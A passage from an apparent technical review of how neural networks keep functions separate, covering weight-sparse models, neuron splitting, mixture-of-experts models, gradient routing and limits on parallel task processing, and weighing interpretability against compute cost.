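|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's weight-sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights. Drori's two models give the best-controlled comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. On the strictest test, the weight-sparse model's rate is about six times the dense model's. The four models stayed in the same order when the researchers changed the threshold or the language model that wrote the rules.

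Most of the benefit of weight sparsity comes from having fewer weights to explain. About 98 percent of the weights in Drori's weight-sparse model are zero, so unexplained weights make up about 1.8 percent of the total, compared with 98.5 percent in the dense model. But even in the weight-sparse models, most nonzero weights have no reliable rule for when they matter. The rules don't describe what a weight does, and they mostly refer to one or two neighbouring tokens, so a weight with a more abstract role would fail the test even if it had only one function.

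### Capability, width and compute

Making a model of fixed total size more weight-sparse shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Gao and colleagues improved this trade-off by making the model wider. When they increased the total number of weights and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, both the loss and the size of the circuits fell.

The positions of the nonzero weights also store information. Choosing them takes about 8 bits per nonzero weight if 1 in 100 weights is nonzero, and about 11 bits if 1 in 1,000 is. A wider model also has fewer connections per neuron, which leaves more room for functions to use different neurons.

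Keeping functions apart takes more compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum comment, Leo Gao writes that weight sparsity is a straightforward way to rule out interference weights, but at "a terrible cost".

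Much of this extra computation may be multiplication by zero. When 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, an ordinary matrix multiplication performs 1,000 multiplications for each useful one. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its dense-matrix units, but only about 60 trillion in the general units that can skip zeros. Skipping zeros can therefore save time only when fewer than about 6 percent of the weights are nonzero, and in Gao and colleagues' tests it saved time below 1 percent.

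Training weight-sparse models is harder to speed up because the method must update every weight, including those now at zero, to choose which to keep. The current method also leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Better training methods could reduce both problems, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised chips would run weight-sparse models less efficiently than dense ones, because they would have to move each weight separately.

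As of November 2025, Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale weight-sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim still listed tests on larger weight-sparse models as future work. Gao and colleagues do not expect these models to match the capability of leading dense ones, so they tried training a weight-sparse model to imitate a dense one layer by layer. In a four-layer model, they changed the weight-sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This approach could help explain a dense model, but the dense model's functions would still share parts.

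### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Separation can also improve performance when the number of nonzero weights is fixed. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) split each neuron of a partly trained network into two or four. They divided the original neuron's inputs among the new neurons without overlap and copied its output weights to each. They then removed the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights unchanged, and continued training.

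In one example, 32 inputs form eight groups of four, and the network must output "true" if every input in at least one group is on. The original network, with eight neurons, was right 78.7 percent of the time. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4 percent when the inputs in each group stayed together, and to 88.7 percent when the inputs were divided at random.

A random split helps because it makes two groups much less likely to share a neuron. If each input goes to either half at random, all eight inputs of two groups land in the same half in only one of 128 splits, on average. But the four inputs of a single group also stay together in only one of eight. With eight original neurons, about a third of the groups would have no neuron that receives all four inputs, which may explain why random splitting worked less well here.

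On image classification, random splits did about as well as splits based on groups of related inputs, and both usually beat the original network. Kong and colleagues conclude that reducing collisions matters more than assigning features precisely. But they acknowledge that their method for grouping inputs probably did not find the true features, so a better grouping might still beat random splits.

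The gains shrank as the networks became wider. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, a 32-neuron network split into 128 neurons matched an unsplit network with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. The experiments used small classifiers, so they do not show how much a transformer would gain.

These results agree with Gao and colleagues' finding that a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights performs better. So keeping functions apart doesn't have to reduce accuracy if a model's size is measured by its nonzero weights alone. But it takes a lot of computation when the hardware also has to process the zeros.

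### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model avoids some of that computation by skipping whole blocks of weights. Each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested that such models might need less superposition because they can have more neurons for the same amount of compute.

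Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this in toy networks that compress and reconstruct 100 features. One network had a single set of 20 dimensions, and the others divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Features handled by different experts could not interfere with each other, but the more experts a network had, the fewer features it represented per dimension.

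The undivided network had a lower reconstruction error, by about 0.03 to 0.08 in loss, but this gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The networks were the same total size, but the divided ones used only 20 to 25 percent of their experts' weights on each input. The undivided network therefore used more compute per input, so its lower error does not show that sharing is more efficient.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared 12 real language models, some mixture-of-experts and some dense, on 58 concepts such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. They tested how well a classifier could detect each concept from one neuron or a small group of neurons. One neuron was often nearly enough in mixture-of-experts models, but the classifier usually needed more in dense models.

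The difference was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time. Mixtral 8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 percent. Total size does not easily explain the result, because OLMoE did better than the dense OLMo even though both have 7 billion parameters. OLMoE uses 1 billion of its parameters per token.

However, the test favours mixture-of-experts models. Herbst and colleagues chose the best expert for each concept, which gave these models many more chances to score well by luck. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. A neuron that detects LaTeX brackets among those tokens might also respond to other tokens that the router never sends it. This filtering reduces interference when the model runs, but it does not show that the neuron has only one function. A fairer test would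 choose the expert using one set of text and score it on another. It would also choose from an equal number of neuron groups in the dense model.

Mixture-of-experts models are already common because they take less compute to run than dense models of similar ability. Some separation can therefore save more compute than it adds, but these models only separate the experts from each other. Functions within one expert can still interfere, and so can features in the residual stream, which all the experts share.

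### Confining a capability to chosen parameters

With weight-sparse training and experts, the training process determines which functions are separated. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way for developers to choose. During training, a mask determines which parts of the network each example can update. For instance, developers could let texts about dangerous viruses update only one block of neurons, then delete that block after training. The mask affects only the updates, so the other parts of the network still contribute to its output on those texts.

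This type of separation can reduce what the network learns. If texts about viruses cannot update the rest of the network, they cannot improve its general knowledge of biology. The separation may also be incomplete, because other parts can learn about viruses from texts that the developers failed to label. Those parts can also come to depend on the chosen block for unrelated tasks. To measure how much the routing hurts performance, researchers could delete the block and compare the network with one trained on the same data without the virus texts. If the first network performs worse, the difference would come from the routing rather than from the missing knowledge of viruses.

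### Faster learning from shared representations

When tasks share representations, practice on one can improve another. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, study this advantage as an explanation for why people struggle to do certain tasks at once. They cite a 2017 finding by Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and others that networks learn a set of tasks faster with shared representations. But tasks that share representations interfere when they run together, so the network has to do them one after another.

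Sagiv and colleagues calculate when faster learning is worth this delay. Each correct task earns one point, but with shared representations the second task in a queue loses c points, the third loses 2c, and so on. If a trial requires m tasks, doing them all correctly in sequence earns m − c·m(m − 1)/2 points. Let S be the expected number of trials on which a given task succeeds with shared representations, and T the number with separate ones. Sharing earns more if

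c < 2·E[m]·(1 − T/S) / E[m(m − 1)]

where E means the average over trials.

In their simulations, 70 percent of trials require one task, and 10 percent each require two, three and four. Suppose there are 1,000 trials, and the success rate reaches one half after 200 trials with shared representations and after 400 with separate ones. Then S is about 800 and T about 600, so sharing is better if c is below 0.4. With 10,000 trials, the limit falls to about 0.03, because the early advantage of sharing matters less over more trials.

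In simulations by Sagiv and colleagues, the learner chose shared representations over a wide range of settings, even when separate ones would eventually have earned more. But they assumed that sharing speeds up learning instead of deriving this from a training method. Their model therefore shows the effects of faster learning but doesn't measure how much sharing speeds up learning in a language model.

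### How many tasks can run at once

Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017), in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, use a graph to work out which tasks interfere. Each task is a line from an input to an output. Suppose a person sees a coloured word and can respond by speaking or pressing a key. This gives four tasks:

| Input | Speak | Press a key |
|---|---|---|
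| Word | Read the word aloud | Press the key for the word |
| Colour | Name the colour aloud | Press the key for the colour |

Two tasks conflict if they share an input or an output, as four of the six possible pairs do. The other two pairs conflict indirectly. Reading the word aloud and pressing the key for the colour share no input or output, but the network has also learned to press a key for the word. Attending to the word to read it therefore also activates a key press, which may be the wrong one. Naming the colour aloud and pressing the key for the word conflict in the same way.

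The network can therefore do only one of the four tasks at a time. If it had learned only to read the word aloud and to press the key for the colour, it could do both at once. Learning either of the other tasks creates a conflict between those two. Giving all four tasks separate pathways also lets the network do two at once, but requires four sets of internal representations instead of two.

In general, a network can run a set of tasks together only if no two of them share an input or output and no other task connects them. The size of the largest such set is the most tasks it can run at once. Petri and colleagues trained 480 small networks on 4 to 30 tasks each and inferred which tasks conflicted from similarities between their activations. The predicted limit almost exactly matched the number of tasks each network could perform together with at least 90 percent accuracy. Their theory also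 predicts that, as a network gets larger, the number of randomly chosen tasks it can run together grows much more slowly than its size.

These results concern small networks and human cognition. In the graph, any shared pathway causes a conflict, but a transformer may be able to separate two tasks by using different directions in the same component or different positions in the text. The limit could apply to a language model only where its tasks compete for the same pathway.

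### A comparison at equal compute

None of these experiments isolates what a network loses by keeping functions apart, because each holds something other than compute constant. Gao and colleagues hold loss constant, Kong and colleagues the number of nonzero weights, and Chaudhari and colleagues the total number of weights. Shi and colleagues define the benefit of superposition by comparing a representation with the best orthogonal one of the same width, so the orthogonal one cannot use more dimensions, which is the main way to avoid interference.

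To measure how keeping functions apart affects compute, researchers could train dense, weight-sparse and mixture-of-experts models on the same text with several compute budgets, then compare how much compute each type needs to match a dense model's loss. They should count compute twice, once for all the operations that current chips perform and once for only the multiplications by nonzero weights. If weight-sparse models needed more compute than dense ones by the first count but not the second, the difference would come mainly from hardware. If they needed more by both counts, sharing would save computation even on chips that could skip every zero without overhead.

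The researchers would also have to measure how much the extra compute increases separation, using tests that do not depend on pruning. They could correct the same facts in each model and measure the damage to other facts, or train each model on a new task and measure what it forgets. Freezing shared components can make a model forget less because it learns less, so each model would have to learn the new task equally well. Comparing models with equal loss would show how much more compute separation takes at a given capability, and comparing models trained with equal compute would show whether a developer with a fixed amount of compute should choose separation.
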